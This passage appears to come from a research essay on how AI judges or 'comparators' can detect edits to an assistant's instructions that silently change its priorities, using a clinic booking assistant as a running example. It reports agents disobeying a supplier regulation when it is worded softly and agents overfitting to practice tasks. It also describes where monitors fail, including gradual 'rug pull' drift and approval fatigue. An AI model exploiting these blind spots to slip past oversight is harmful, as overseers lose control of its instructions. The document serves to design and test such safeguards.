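People can argue about whether a twin is truly harmless. *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (2026) uses a design that avoids much of the argument. It keeps the request, the target and the checking program fixed, and changes only the wording of the constraint. The clinic could treat "Offer at most three slots" and "Never offer more than three slots" the same way, since a program can count the slots. The study summarises a model set's sensitivity to wording as

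> *G* = max *C*(*f*) − min *C*(*f*)

where *C*(*f*) is the average compliance under wording *f*. This measures behaviour, so a large gap wouldn't make a comparator's "same" wrong.

### Order and conditions

An edit can reverse the ranking sentence to "Filling appointment slots comes before this" using the same six words as the original. The patient with chest pain now waits until the slots are full. An embedding comparator is likely to miss this edit, and so is a rule-by-rule comparator that lists duties without their ranking. Asking "If the assistant can do only one of these now, which must it do?" exposes the change.

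Its twin moves the slot-filling goal to the top of the paragraph. This doesn't change the goal's priority, though it makes the goal look more important, because a separate sentence still puts the nurse first. If the clinic had introduced its priorities with "in order of importance", the same move would have changed them. A comparator therefore has to check whether anything in the text gives position a meaning, and a useful question to add is "Does any sentence make the order of these items matter?"

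Position also matters in the comparator's own prompt. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave models an original document and an edited one and asked which lines were missing. They scored the answers with F1, which falls when a model overlooks missing lines or names lines that are still there. Putting the task instructions after the documents lowered Claude 3.7 Sonnet's F1 from 78.8% to 66.1% on poems, but only from 94.3% to 93.7% on number sequences. These results are a reason to test where the comparator's question goes, but they don't measure whether models notice two goals changing places.

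The subordinating condition is a smaller version of candidate B. B also deleted the ranking sentence, but this edit keeps it, so a comparator that looks for the ranking will find it unchanged. However, the duty that the sentence ranks now starts only once the schedule is secured. Asking which goal ranks higher could get the old answer from both versions. It is better to ask, "It is nine o'clock, two slots are open and a patient reports chest pain. Does the assistant have to call a nurse yet?" The twin also replaces "at once" with a time clause, but a patient who has described urgent symptoms already satisfies that clause.

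Models have trouble following conditional instructions. *One Step at a Time* (2026) cites AgentIF, a benchmark on which even the best model perfectly followed fewer than 30% of instructions for agents. A substantial share of the failures on conditional rules came from misjudging whether the condition held. Comparing conditions in two texts is a different task, but doing it well probably requires the same ability.

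### Weaker duties and new exceptions

Changing "must" to "should" is a shorter version of candidate D, and it matters in the same situation, when the only nurse is on another call. A general same-or-changed prompt is likely to miss the edit if the model treats both words as expressing an obligation.

There is some evidence that language models take words like "must" and "should" as signs of a duty even where people don't. In *Deontological Keyword Bias*, Park, Lee and Choi (2025) asked seven older models, including GPT-4o, whether sentences were "deontic", meaning that they expressed a duty. In a set of sentences about duties, the models said yes to 98% of those with either word. In a set of everyday sentences that people had not classed as duties, they said yes to 86% of those with "must" and 79% of those with "should". Negating the obligation word, as in "must not", made little difference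 on the everyday set. GPT-4o said yes to 98% of these sentences with or without the negation.

Those last answers are correct, because a prohibition is a kind of duty. But a comparator that reduces each rule to "obligation: yes" will give "must", "should" and "must not" the same label. For the softened nurse rule, the prompt should include the question "Could the assistant decide against a handover and still comply?"

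*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested how wording affects behaviour by having twelve models act as a company's purchasing assistant. The system prompt included a regulation on certified suppliers, which cost nearly twice as much as the others. When the prompt said the regulation "requires" certified suppliers and mentioned no fine, ten of the models complied every time. When it neutrally stated that the state had enacted a regulation, Qwen 3.5 Flash still complied every time, but compliance fell to 60% for Grok 4.1 Fast and 32% for Gemma 4 31B.

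The neutral sentence quoted in the paper also omits the word "certified", so part of the drop may come from removing a requirement rather than softening it. In a separate test of single verbs, which is closer to the clinic's edit, compliance by Grok and DeepSeek V3.2 collapsed when "expects" became "recommends". The same softening can therefore be harmless with one model and serious with another, which is a good reason to judge it from the text.

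Edits can also make a rule stricter. *The Deontic Gap* (2026) reports that AI-written text uses "should" and "have to" less often than human writing does, and "must" and "need to" more often. Suppose the clinic's instructions said that the assistant should offer patients their usual doctor, and a model changed "should" to "must" while editing. When that doctor is fully booked, the assistant can no longer offer an open slot with another doctor. The study compares finished texts, so it doesn't show that models make rules stricter when they edit them, but a test set should include edits of this kind.

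One remedy is to give the words fixed meanings. RFC 2119, a 1997 document for writers of internet standards, defines MUST, SHOULD and MAY as different levels of requirement. In *One Step at a Time*, rewriting written procedures with these keywords raised DeepSeek V3.2's task success from 61% to 83%, but the keywords alone had almost no effect. The successful rewrite also named the exact tools, set decision thresholds and spelled out unusual cases. Someone could describe such a rewrite as "formalising" the clinic's instructions, even though each new threshold could change a priority.

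The new exception affects a patient who reports chest pain at 9 a.m. and already has an appointment at 4 p.m. Under the reference version, the assistant sends that patient to a nurse. Under the candidate, it keeps the appointment, and the patient waits seven hours. A comparator that uses prepared cases will miss this change unless one of them includes an existing appointment. It could instead ask the model to find such a case: "Describe a patient with urgent symptoms whom the assistant need not hand over, and copy the words that allow it." The twin excludes only people the rule never covered, though the phrase "does not apply" makes it look like an exception to a safety rule too.

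Exceptions and prohibitions often depend on small words such as "not", which recent models still handle badly in some tasks. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked eight models questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and then "What is not the capital of Spain?" When a model had answered the original question correctly, it gave the same answer to the negated version in 37% to 71% of cases, depending on the model. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in about 40% of cases and GPT-5.6 Luna in 52%. Models repeated the original answer more often when they were more confident of it.

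These are strange questions, and a comparator given both versions together is more likely to detect an added "not". The result is more worrying for a comparator that answers the cases separately for each version, because a model that predicts with high confidence that the nurse comes first might miss the "not".

### Definitions and scope

Redefining the term leaves the text of the Priorities section unchanged. A patient whose chest pain started this morning hasn't had a doctor confirm it, so the nurse rule no longer applies and the assistant keeps filling slots. A rule-by-rule comparator will match the nurse rule with an identical copy and may treat the new sentence under Purpose as a helpful clarification. A diff shows that sentence but not the rule that depends on it. The comparator should determine who counts as having urgent symptoms under each version, and whether this patient does.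 The twin renames the term everywhere, which makes it much more visible, but the same patients still qualify.

Candidate C widened the scope by adding "related health questions". Deleting "only" to leave "You handle bookings" is a subtler way to widen it. The new sentence doesn't invite questions about medicines, but it no longer rules them out, so an assistant could answer the patient who asks about stopping a blood thinner and still comply. A general prompt may miss this change because everything left in the sentence is true of both versions. Asking "Which sentence stops the assistant from answering questions about medicines?" should expose it, since the candidate has no such sentence.

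This label is open to dispute because some people would read "You handle bookings" as a limit even without "only". A tester should get a second person's verdict before counting a comparator's answer as wrong. The twin is easier to label because Purpose already covered all three activities it lists, although the original listed only one.

### Noticing what is gone

Many edits, such as deleting "only", require a classifier to notice missing text. *AbsenceBench* suggests that models are much worse at noticing deletions than additions. In the main experiment, Fu and colleagues removed about a tenth of the content from poems, number sequences and proposed code changes, then gave 14 models the original and the shortened version. Gemini 2.5 Flash with extra reasoning had the best average F1, at 71.2%. No model scored above 40.0% on the code changes. When the researchers inserted lines instead of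 removing them, the three models they tested scored at least 86.2% on code changes and nearly 99.5% on poems.

Performance also tended to fall when fewer lines were missing, so a comparator may struggle to find one deleted sentence. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence of how current ones would perform. Putting a marker wherever a line was missing improved performance by 35.7% on average. An ordinary diff can supply those markers because it finds every deleted line, so a prompt-based comparator should receive a list of deletions along with the two texts.

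A diff doesn't show whether deleted content still appears elsewhere in different words. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, studied a harder task of this kind. They built 500 pairs of clinical notes, each with a sound note and a copy containing one error, and asked language models to judge the notes against the transcript of the consultation. They measured how often the faulty copy got the worse score, counting ties as half, so guessing would give 0.50. Eight judge designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on this measure when the error was an addition or alteration, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 when it was an omission.

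Repeating the question or changing the answer format helped only slightly. Listing facts from the transcript and checking each one against the note helped more, raising the score for omissions to 0.79 on a held-out set. But the best method caught only 36.9% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of sound ones. A comparator has an advantage here because it receives the original document rather than a rambling conversation. The result still supports having rule-by-rule comparators list the rules from the reference version alone and then look for each one in the candidate, since a list made from the candidate is unlikely to include a rule that the candidate lacks.

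The list didn't help much when the missing fact was still stated under another heading. The method with the best overall detection caught 4 of the 57 notes where this happened. Candidate E is a related case because a weaker line survives under Escalation. A comparator should check whether the surviving line requires everything the deleted one did.

### A later section that overrides an earlier one

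The last edit in the table leaves Priorities unchanged but adds a sentence under Escalation, so the chest-pain patient at nine o'clock now waits for the slots to fill. Any comparator that works section by section will pass Priorities, and it may also pass Escalation, because a rule about when to hand over seems to belong there. Filters that compare only rules on the same subject could also fail if the program files one rule under "nurse" and the other under "schedule".

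The comparator has to search the whole text, with a prompt such as "Copy every sentence, under any heading, that affects when the assistant calls a nurse. If two of them conflict, which one applies?" In the twin, the added sentence mentions a conflict and specifies which section the assistant should follow. A comparator looking for overrides may flag this sentence, even though it confirms the existing order of priority.

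These edits are easy to find in a text with four short sections and harder to find in one with thousands of words. Research on contracts provides some evidence about longer documents. In *Better Call CLAUSE*, Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025) used a language model to plant flaws in contracts, including omissions, inconsistent terms and contradictions between sections. They gave four models the original and altered contracts and asked whether there were any discrepancies. No model exceeded 56% accuracy in any category. For contradictions between sections in one of the two contract collections, accuracy ranged from 34.5% for GPT-4o-mini to 53.4% for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

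Gemini 2.5 Flash's results show why the harmless twins are necessary. The model flagged 90.1% of the contracts with those contradictions, but fewer than half of its warnings were correct. In a related task, where models had to identify the flawed passages, adding a worked example to the prompt reduced misses but increased false flags.

The models tested were older and mostly small. The question was also ambiguous, because "any discrepancies" could mean differences between the two versions or untidy drafting already in the original. The study is better evidence against vague prompts than against using a current model to compare long texts.

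Conflicts between priorities can also be harder to find than those in tests of instruction-following. *ConInstruct* (2025), a benchmark for detecting and resolving conflicts in instructions, includes constraints on which keywords a response must contain, how often and in what order. Instructions to use a word and to avoid it conflict in every response, whereas the clinic's two rules conflict only when a patient with urgent symptoms arrives before ten and a slot is open. A comparator has to construct that case to detect the conflict.

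### Small steps and a moving reference

Suppose the clinic uses a comparator that scores risk from 0 to 1 and raises an alarm above 0.30. Over several months, the assistant's scope grows in five steps. The scores are invented.

| Scope after the edit | Score against the last accepted version | Score against the approved text |
|---|---|---|
| Bookings and directions to the clinic | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Also how to prepare for an appointment | 0.15 | 0.25 |
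| Also which medicines to skip beforehand | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| Also the side effects of those medicines | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| Bookings and related health questions | 0.15 | 0.60 |

In this example, checking each edit against the last accepted version never raises the alarm, because each accepted edit becomes the reference for the next. Checking against the approved text, which stays fixed, raises it at the third edit, when the assistant first gives advice about medicines.

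The five small scores add up to 0.75, but the final comparison with the approved text gives 0.60. There's no reason for the two to match. For a true measure of distance *d*, such as the number of characters that someone must change, the total over the steps is only an upper limit:

> *d*(*v*₀, *v*₅) ≤ *d*(*v*₀, *v*₁) + *d*(*v*₁, *v*₂) + … + *d*(*v*₄, *v*₅)

Here *v*₀ is the approved text and *v*₅ is the text after the fifth edit. If one step undoes another, the overall distance can be zero. A language model's risk score is a judgement and isn't bound by this limit. One edit might move the definition of urgent symptoms into a separate list, and a later one might replace the list with a link that the assistant can't open. Each edit looks minor, but together they leave the nurse rule with no symptoms to apply to. Adding up the small scores is therefore a poor substitute for comparing the latest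 version with the approved one.

A fixed reference can also fail, because one changed rule may hardly affect the overall score of a long text. When Fox and colleagues checked notes against their lists of facts, sound notes covered 95.3% of the facts on average and notes with an omission covered 92.9%, which left little room for a threshold between them. With false alarms at 2.1%, a threshold on the average caught 7.6% of the faulty notes. Using the same verdicts to flag any note that lacked a critical fact caught 20.6%. The clinic should likewise raise an alarm when any important rule differs from the approved text, even if the overall score has barely changed.

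Security researchers recognise the gradual pattern in tool descriptions. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) lists 38 kinds of threat to systems that use the Model Context Protocol. Its category for rug pulls includes the example "Gradual Behavior Drift", a series of small changes that raise no alarm separately but together turn a harmless tool into a malicious one. The paper includes only categories with evidence of a successful attack, but the evidence here is for rug pulls in general and doesn't show how common the gradual version is.

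Their remedies include stored hashes and repeated approval, as in ETDI. These would detect all five of the clinic's edits. But if each approval replaces the stored hash, the user is back to a rolling reference, with a person making the small judgements instead of a model. Shen and colleagues also list approval fatigue as a threat, because people who get frequent requests learn to accept them unread. They describe permissions that build up in a similar way because nobody removes them, as when a tool gains write access for a new feature and keeps it after the feature is gone.

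A fixed reference stops being useful when the clinic deliberately changes what the assistant is for. Suppose the clinic hires a nurse to supervise health advice and approves the wider scope. Every later version that keeps this scope will trigger the same warning about health questions when compared with the old text, and someone reading the warnings could easily miss a new one about a softened nurse rule. An edit that restored "bookings only" would also get a perfect score against the old reference, even though it would undo the clinic's decision.

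The clinic therefore has to replace the reference when it approves a new purpose. Whoever approves it should read the full difference between the new text and the old reference, because reading only the latest edit would leave earlier edits unexamined. Between approvals, the comparator can check each candidate against both the last accepted version and the approved reference, so that the editor sees what the latest edit changed and how much the text has changed since the last approval.

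## Experiments with edits whose effect is known

A miss rate is only as reliable as the answer key used to calculate it. Researchers can build a key by planting the edits themselves, by running software before and after a change, or by asking a person, as long as the answers don't come from the model under test. A limited search of research papers found no benchmark with such a key for priority changes in system prompts. The error rates from the most similar experiments don't transfer to the clinic's comparator, but some of their findings about which material to show the model and which question to ask it probably do.

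### A gate for edits that fit too closely

The published design closest to a comparator is the gate in Harmony Harness, a system by Yu and colleagues in which a language model rewrites a coding agent over several generations. The agent must write code that passes its tests and withstands a known attack. The gate is meant to catch overfitting, or edits that raise the score on the practice tasks without helping on others. When the researchers ran an older method, the Darwin Gödel Machine, several of its edited agents assumed that every bug was of one kind, such as a read past the end of a block of memory. The search kept this assumption because it was right often enough on the practice tasks.

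For each edit, a single model call returns the risk score described earlier and a line naming what the edit seems to fit too closely. The call checks for overfitting, but the clinic is asking a different question. Candidate B isn't tailored to any particular patient, so the call could correctly return a low score.

The judge model receives the edit and its diagnosis but not the records of the tasks the agent failed. Yu and colleagues explain that a judge that sees a real failure can justify as principled any edit that addresses it, and ends up accepting everything. They give no figures for this. The judge may still see some failures, because the diagnosis format described elsewhere in the paper includes one to three concrete ones. They also set up a comparison of the judge with and without the diagnosis, since a stated reason might help it identify an edit's purpose or might give it an excuse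 to accept the edit, but the paper doesn't report the result.

The worry applies to the clinic too. The colleague who wrote B might attach a note about how much half-empty mornings cost. A model that reads the note may judge whether B solves that problem instead of whether B changes the priorities. Until somebody measures the effect, it seems safer to keep the editor's reasons out of the comparator's prompt.

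To test the gate, Yu and colleagues took five real edits that the search had accepted, made 15 copies of each resulting agent, and planted one edit in each copy.

| Group | Planted edits per agent | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical | 4 | Use a hand-written repair recipe if the code belongs to the libpng project |
| Structural | 4 | Set the number of retries to whatever scores best on the practice tasks |
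| Semantic | 3 | Add a rule of thumb to the prompt that fits the practice tasks' mix of crashes but is false in general |
| Suspicious but general | 4 | Name a tool after the benchmark although its code would work anywhere |

The judge scores the originals and the copies in random order, three times each, for a total of 240 calls. A copy differs from its original only by the planted edit, so the length or subject of the original edit can't explain a difference in scores. The last group serves the same purpose as the clinic's harmless twins. It includes a tool that builds the program and runs the attack against it. The tool looks specific to the benchmark, but it was the most useful mechanism in the researchers' own best agent, so a gate that rejected it would do more harm than good.

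An instruction that names a practice task is an overfit on its face, so the lexical and structural labels need no further proof. For the other two groups, the researchers run the agent with and without the planted edit and calculate

> Δ = (*p*₁ − *p*₀) − (*u*₁ − *u*₀)

where *p*₀ and *p*₁ are the shares of 30 practice tasks that the agent solves correctly and securely without and with the planted edit, and *u*₀ and *u*₁ are the same shares for 60 tasks that the search never used. A real overfit gains on the practice tasks and gains nothing on the others, so Δ is large. For a general edit it is close to zero. The researchers relabel or drop any semantic plant that fails this test before they score the judge. One practice task is worth 3.3 points, so a mild overfit would be hard to tell from luck.

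The clinic couldn't copy this step. Scores can show overfitting because it is defined in terms of scores, but a priority change is a change in what the text requires. A behavioural check could wrongly relabel candidate E as harmless, since behaviour may stay the same after the rule is removed. A second reader therefore has to check priority edits independently.

The appendix describes all of this in detail but reports no detection rate, false alarm rate or threshold for any group. The gate is therefore useful as a design but does not yet show how often such a judge is right. Even full results would be imprecise for the subtle edits, because there are only 15 semantic copies. A judge that caught all 15 could still have a true miss rate of up to about 18% at the 95% confidence level.

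In the paper's one result about measured effects, Yu and colleagues compared 31 evolved agents in pairs, measuring how much their code and prompts differed and how far apart their scores were. The correlation was 0.03, or almost zero. Some pairs with no measured difference in text had scores 0.9 apart, on a scale that ends at about 1.4. This is evidence against judging an edit by its size, although the agents contained a lot of ordinary program code as well as instructions.

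### Thresholds set on planted edits

A threshold chosen on planted edits may not work well on real ones, as Fox and colleagues found with their judges of clinical notes. One of their prompts produced a score for each note, and flagging every note below 10 worked well on the constructed pairs, where at least 90% of sound notes scored 10. Only 55.8% of real notes with no recorded error scored 10, so the same threshold flagged 44.2% of them.

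Lowering the threshold to 7 brought false alarms down to 5.2%, but the prompt then caught only 25.3% of the notes with real errors. The false alarm rate ranged from 30% to 71% across the three transcription products that generated the notes. If the clinic tunes a comparator on planted edits, it should expect to move the threshold after scoring a batch of harmless edits by its own staff, who won't reword text the same way as whoever wrote the test.

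### Asking about one rule instead of the whole change

Anand (2026), in *Impact Is Not Invalidation*, studied what to ask the model. The coding agent in the study stores notes about a program, such as "this function returns a pair of values", and must discard any note that a change to the program makes false.

In the experiment, the stored notes are automated tests, which Anand calls claims. A claim counted as true if its test passed ten times out of ten before a change, and as "flipped" if the same test failed after the change. The answer key comes from running code, without human or model judgement. None of the first 1,005 claims flipped, because software projects block changes that break an existing test, and programmers who change behaviour on purpose update the test at the same time. Anand therefore ran the old tests against the new code, which yielded 184 flips among 10,369 claims from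 23 Python libraries.

The main comparison used 604 claims, 151 of them flipped, from libraries that were not used in writing the prompts. Two of the five methods in the table are prompts to Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a cheap Google model, and the other three use no language model. The miss rates and false alarm rates were calculated from the published counts.

| Method | Miss rate | False alarm rate | Precision |
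|---|---|---|---|
| Flag the claim if a file it uses changed | 70% | 38% | 0.21 |
| Flag it if a function or other named item it uses changed | 46% | 28% | 0.39 |
| Flag it if the test runs any changed line (a tool called testmon) | 13% | 41% | 0.41 |
| Ask the model whether the change preserves behaviour | 31% | 56% | 0.29 |
| Ask the model whether this claim still holds | 28% | 6% | 0.79 |

Precision is the share of flagged claims that had actually flipped. Flagging every claim would score 0.25 here, so asking whether a change preserved behaviour did barely better than that. A flag could be wrong even when the model was right about the code. In one example, a change removed an error check from the function nth_combination, and the model correctly answered that behaviour had changed. But the stored claim was about a different function, all_equal, which the change didn't touch, so the answer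 was no use for deciding whether to keep the claim.

The last method's prompt included the claim and the behaviour prompt didn't, but this explains little of the difference in precision. When Anand added the claim to the behaviour prompt without changing the question, precision rose only from 0.29 to 0.30. With Claude Opus 5, a much stronger model, it rose from 0.31 to 0.33, while asking about the claim gave 0.97. The prompts' difference in tone doesn't explain the claim prompt's low number of false alarms either. The behaviour prompt tells the model to report a change only when existing users of the code would notice, while the claim prompt tells it to report a flip if there is any plausible way the test could fail, which should produce more false alarms.

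Across five models with a roughly 40-fold range in price, precision stayed between 0.29 and 0.33 on the behaviour question but ranged from 0.71 to 0.97 on the claim question, where better, more expensive models mainly reduced false alarms. Opus 5 flagged 19% of the claims, so given its precision, it still missed about a quarter of the flips. A clinic that cares most about misses would therefore gain less from the upgrade than its precision alone would indicate.

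The controls rule out some shortcuts. When Anand paired claims with unrelated changes, the claim prompt flagged none. Renaming variables and replacing comments in the claims left 95.6% of verdicts unchanged. The result also held on changes made after the models' training cutoff, though that set had only 22 flips.

### How far the lesson carries over to prose

For the clinic, this method would start with a list of claims about the approved text, such as "a patient with urgent symptoms reaches a nurse before the assistant fills any slot" and "the assistant doesn't answer questions about medicines". The comparator would then check each claim separately. Candidate B violates the first claim and candidate C violates the second. A new telephone number violates neither, although a model asked whether the assistant's behaviour stays the same should answer no.

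In one of Anand's tests, a model rewrote every claim as an ordinary sentence without seeing the change or the right answer. Precision fell from 0.79 to 0.71 and recall (the share of flips caught) from 0.72 to 0.67, but the method still did far better than the behaviour question. The changes were still code, where a function either returns a pair or doesn't. A phrase like "where practical" has no such definite result, and nobody seems to have run the experiment with both the claim and the edit in prose.

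The benefit is also likely to be smaller for a comparator. Most changes to a program alter something, so "does this preserve behaviour?" is an unusually poor filter for one particular claim. The comparator's question, "Did any priority change?", is much narrower, and it is the question the clinic wants answered. The claims only help to break that question into parts.

Those parts add up. If each question has a false alarm rate *f* and the errors are independent, the chance that a harmless edit triggers at least one warning over *k* claims is

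> 1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ

With 20 claims and the cheap model's 6% error rate, the chance of at least one error is about 72%. The published figures for Opus 5 imply an error rate below 1%, which would lower that chance to about 12%. Errors on the same edit are probably not independent, so the true chances may be lower, but a clinic with a long list of claims has a good reason to pay for the better model.

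Rare changes cause trouble as well. A quarter of the claims in the test set had flipped, compared with 1.78% of those that Anand collected. If *b* is the share of real changes and *m* is the miss rate, then

> precision = *b*(1 − *m*) / [*b*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *b*)*f*]

At the lower rate, the cheap model's precision on the claim question falls from 0.79 to 0.17, so about five warnings in six would be false. Its precision on the behaviour question falls to 0.02. To predict how many warnings deserve attention, the clinic would first have to find out how many of its own edits change a priority.

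A list of claims, like a set of prepared cases, covers only what somebody thought to write down. Asking about each claim is therefore a good addition to a general question about priorities, but it would be risky to drop the general question.

### New statements that conflict with old ones

*Semantic Commit* (Vaithilingam, Kim and colleagues, 2025) studies texts much closer to the clinic's. These are "intent specifications", lists of goals, preferences and requirements that people write to steer an AI agent, including CLAUDE.md files and the rules files of the programming tool Cursor. When a user wants to add a statement to such a list, the software looks for existing items that conflict with it.

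Searching for items with similar wording doesn't work well here, because recognising a conflict can take several steps of reasoning. For example, the clinic's later override, "Before ten in the morning, finish filling slots before any handover", doesn't mention symptoms, so a reader has to know that the handover is what happens to urgent patients. The system turns the list into a knowledge graph, a network linking the things the items mention, and uses those links to retrieve the items that the new statement may affect. The interface then highlights possible conflicts in red or pink according to their degree. A language model can propose new wording, which the interface marks for a person to check.

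Vaithilingam and colleagues built a benchmark of specifications from several settings to compare this retrieval with earlier methods, then watched 12 people use the tool. Each participant added information to existing lists (game designs and AI memories) using both the new interface and ChatGPT Canvas, OpenAI's document editor. Half the participants first had the software flag conflicts without changing anything, then settled each conflict separately, although a button could revise the whole document. They didn't report a significantly higher workload than with the more automated Canvas. A study of 12 people could easily miss a moderate difference, but the result suggests that a comparator should point to the affected rules and leave the rewriting to a later step.

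Checking new statements against old ones covers only some edits. It suits an added sentence, such as the later override, and it could catch B if the software compared B's new wording with "at once". Candidate E and the removal of "only" from the scope rule just delete text, so there is no new statement to check.

A sentence can also mention a change without making it. *Suggested Change Is a Separate Test for Memory-Retirement Gates* (2026) studies this problem in AI memory, where a gate decides whether something a user has just said makes a stored memory out of date. In its tests, the gate retired none of 313 memories in control cases where nothing conflicted. In 97 other cases, the user had only hinted at a change and the gate should have asked for confirmation, but it retired the memory in 39.2% of them. A more cautious variant reduced this to 15.5%. However, the share of real changes it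 caught was 15.3 percentage points lower, which was more than the ten-point drop the researchers had decided in advance to accept.

The gate probably got a perfect score on the controls partly because they were easy. On 18 other compatible pairs, taken from the part of the test about changes, it wrongly retired four memories. For the clinic, the equivalent of a hint would be a line such as "The clinic is considering whether the assistant should answer health questions." This line gives the assistant no new permission, so a comparator that calls it domain creep raises a false alarm. But an assistant may well take the line as encouragement, so the clinic might prefer to keep it out of the instructions however the comparator classifies it.

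### Deciding whether two requests ask for the same thing

A comparator has to recognise when two differently worded texts ask for the same thing. *Edit Recommendation* (Kikuta, 2026) required a judge for nearly the same decision. The study tests whether models can predict what a user will ask a chatbot to change next, so the judge has to decide whether a predicted request would lead to the same edit as the real one.

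The judge, Claude Haiku 5.5, works from a list of requirements, each naming a part of the document and the change to make there. For example, "Shorten the reminder and put the phone number first" contains two requirements. The judge labels each requirement as satisfied, contradicted or absent in the predicted request, which counts as a match only if it satisfies all of them. The judge runs three times, and the majority result is used.

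A language model writes the lists, and Kikuta also gives it a paraphrase of the real request to check them. If the paraphrase doesn't satisfy the list, the list depends too much on the original wording, and the model revises it, for up to three rounds. The clinic could likewise check its list of rules against candidate A, which should satisfy all of them.

To validate the judge, one person read 100 pairs without seeing its verdicts. Half were pairs that the judge had called matches and half were pairs that it hadn't. The two agreed on 93. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.86:

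> κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ) = (0.93 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.86

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. The judge agreed with the person on 91 of the 96 pairs where its three votes were unanimous, and on two of the four where they split two to one. Four pairs are too few to estimate an agreement rate, but sending split votes to a person seems sensible. It would miss five of the seven disagreements, though, because the judge's votes on those pairs were unanimous. The judge may have made the same mistake in all three votes.

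This is the most encouraging result so far for a prompt-based judge, but it probably overstates how well a comparator would do. Many of the non-matching pairs must be easy, such as a prediction that the user will ask for a shorter text when the user actually asked for a translation. The hard cases for a comparator are pairs of texts that differ in only one phrase, and the validation didn't specifically target those. It also relied on one annotator, so it doesn't measure how often two people would disagree.

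The matching rule needs a change as well. Kikuta's judge accepts extra details in a prediction if they don't conflict with the real request. That is reasonable for a suggestion button. In a comparator it would let domain creep through, because "You handle bookings and related health questions" satisfies the requirement to handle bookings and adds something. The clinic would have to run the check in both directions:

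> same(*r*, *c*) = match(*c*, *r*) × match(*r*, *c*)

Each match is 1 or 0. The first is 1 if the candidate *c* satisfies every rule in the reference *r*, and the second is 1 if the reference satisfies every rule in the candidate. Candidate C scores 0 on the second match because the reference never allowed health questions.

### Which edits researchers have tested

Several of the clinic's most dangerous edits have no close equivalent in any of these experiments. *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks* inserted changes of meaning into documents and found that models varied widely in how similar they judged a sentence and its negation. It left changes in quantity and in time, such as the delay in candidate B, for future work.

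There is more evidence on deletions, but it covers the simplest case. Fu and colleagues' benchmark removes whole lines, and they warn that solving it wouldn't show that a model can handle omissions in general. Candidate E is a harder case because a weaker line survives.

For widened scope, at least, there is a method to follow. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) describes how to edit scientific sentences to change their scope, and how to make control edits that change only the wording and must leave the claim true of exactly the same population and conditions. A second model, from a different family, checks each pair and reports whether the new sentence is broader, narrower or the same in scope. People assign the final labels, because testing against a model's labels would only show whether two models agree. The same method would work for an instruction such as "bookings only".

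Patsakis and colleagues recommend testing each new version against the old one and checking for contradictory instructions, but they leave to future work whether differences between prompts predict differences in behaviour.

The table lists the closest test found for each type of edit, including some tests from earlier sections. Only the work on agent harnesses used edits to an AI system's own instructions, and it mixed them with edits to program code.

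| Type of edit | Closest test with known answers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed ranking of two goals | None found | |
| Added condition or delay | None found | |
| New exception | None found | |
| Domain creep in small steps | None found | |
| "Must" weakened to "should" | Park and colleagues, on single sentences | Models mostly treated both words as duties |
| Added or removed "not" | *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks*, on documents | Scores varied widely between models |
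| Redefined term | Roy Choudhury and colleagues, on contracts with inconsistent terms | No model above 56% accuracy |
| Override in another section | Roy Choudhury and colleagues, on contracts that contradict themselves | 34.5% to 53.4% accuracy in one collection |
| Widened scope | *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, on scientific sentences | A method for making and labelling the edits |
| Deleted text, both versions shown | Fu and colleagues, on poems, numbers and code | Best average F1 of 71.2% |
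| Missing fact, source shown | Fox and colleagues, on clinical notes | At best 36.9% caught, with 6.2% false alarms |
| One named rule broken | Anand, on code | 72% caught, with 6% false alarms, by the cheapest model |
| Rule that fits the practice tasks too closely | Yu and colleagues, on agent harnesses | No rates published |
| Same request in other words | Kikuta, on requests to a chatbot | Judge and person agreed on 93 of 100 pairs |

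## What reviews of real instruction files show

Planted edits have known answers because they are written for a test. Yang and colleagues instead studied edits that programmers had proposed in the course of their work on GitHub, a site where software projects keep their code and discuss changes to it. Programmers propose changes there by opening a pull request, which shows the edited files and lets other people comment before the project accepts them. The study covers 2,870 pull requests that changed at least one instruction file, in 2,246 projects with more than 100 stars, a rough measure of popularity. It didn't test a comparator, so it is evidence about the reviews that a comparator would support or replace.

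### Most edits pass without a real review

The researchers called a comment substantive if it raised at least one concern about the content, placement, naming or governance of the instruction text. Even a remark about a typo counted, but most pull requests had no substantive comments.

| What happened to the instruction file | Pull requests |
|---|---|
| No person or AI reviewer commented on the pull request | 721 |
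| Reviewers commented, but not on the instruction file | 949 |
| Reviewers commented on the file without raising a concern | 408 |
| At least one comment raised a concern about the file | 792 |

The paper reports that 71.9% of the pull requests received no substantive review, although these counts give 72.4%. Both figures are probably too low for instruction edits in general, because the sample excludes pull requests that received no comment, not even an automatic notice, from an account other than the author's.

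The 949 pull requests in the second row would count as reviewed in most statistics. But 69% of all the pull requests also changed other kinds of file, with a median of four, and reviewers often discussed only those. If a colleague at the clinic submitted candidate B together with a new calendar page, reviewers could discuss only the calendar page and approve both.

Comments on the instruction file weren't always useful either. Yang and colleagues counted 73.9% of human comments and 57.4% of AI comments as substantive. The other human comments were mostly quick approvals such as "LGTM" ("looks good to me"), while the other AI comments mostly summarized the change. A summary of candidate B might read "clarifies when the assistant refers urgent patients to a nurse", which would make the edit look safer than it is.

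### What people and AI reviewers comment on

The researchers sorted the substantive comments into 16 types of concern without knowing who wrote each one. The percentages below are shares of all 2,687 comments by people and all 2,042 comments by AI reviewers.

| Concern | Question behind it | People | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure or formatting | Are the spelling and layout right? | 2.8% | 19.0% |
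| Executability | Do the commands, paths and links work? | 5.1% | 8.2% |
| Consistency | Does the text conflict with another rule or file? | 4.5% | 11.6% |
| Factual accuracy | Are its claims about the project true? | 7.8% | 2.5% |
| Stale | Was it true once but not any more? | 2.8% | 0.2% |
| Hallucinated | Does it mention something that never existed? | 1.5% | 0.3% |
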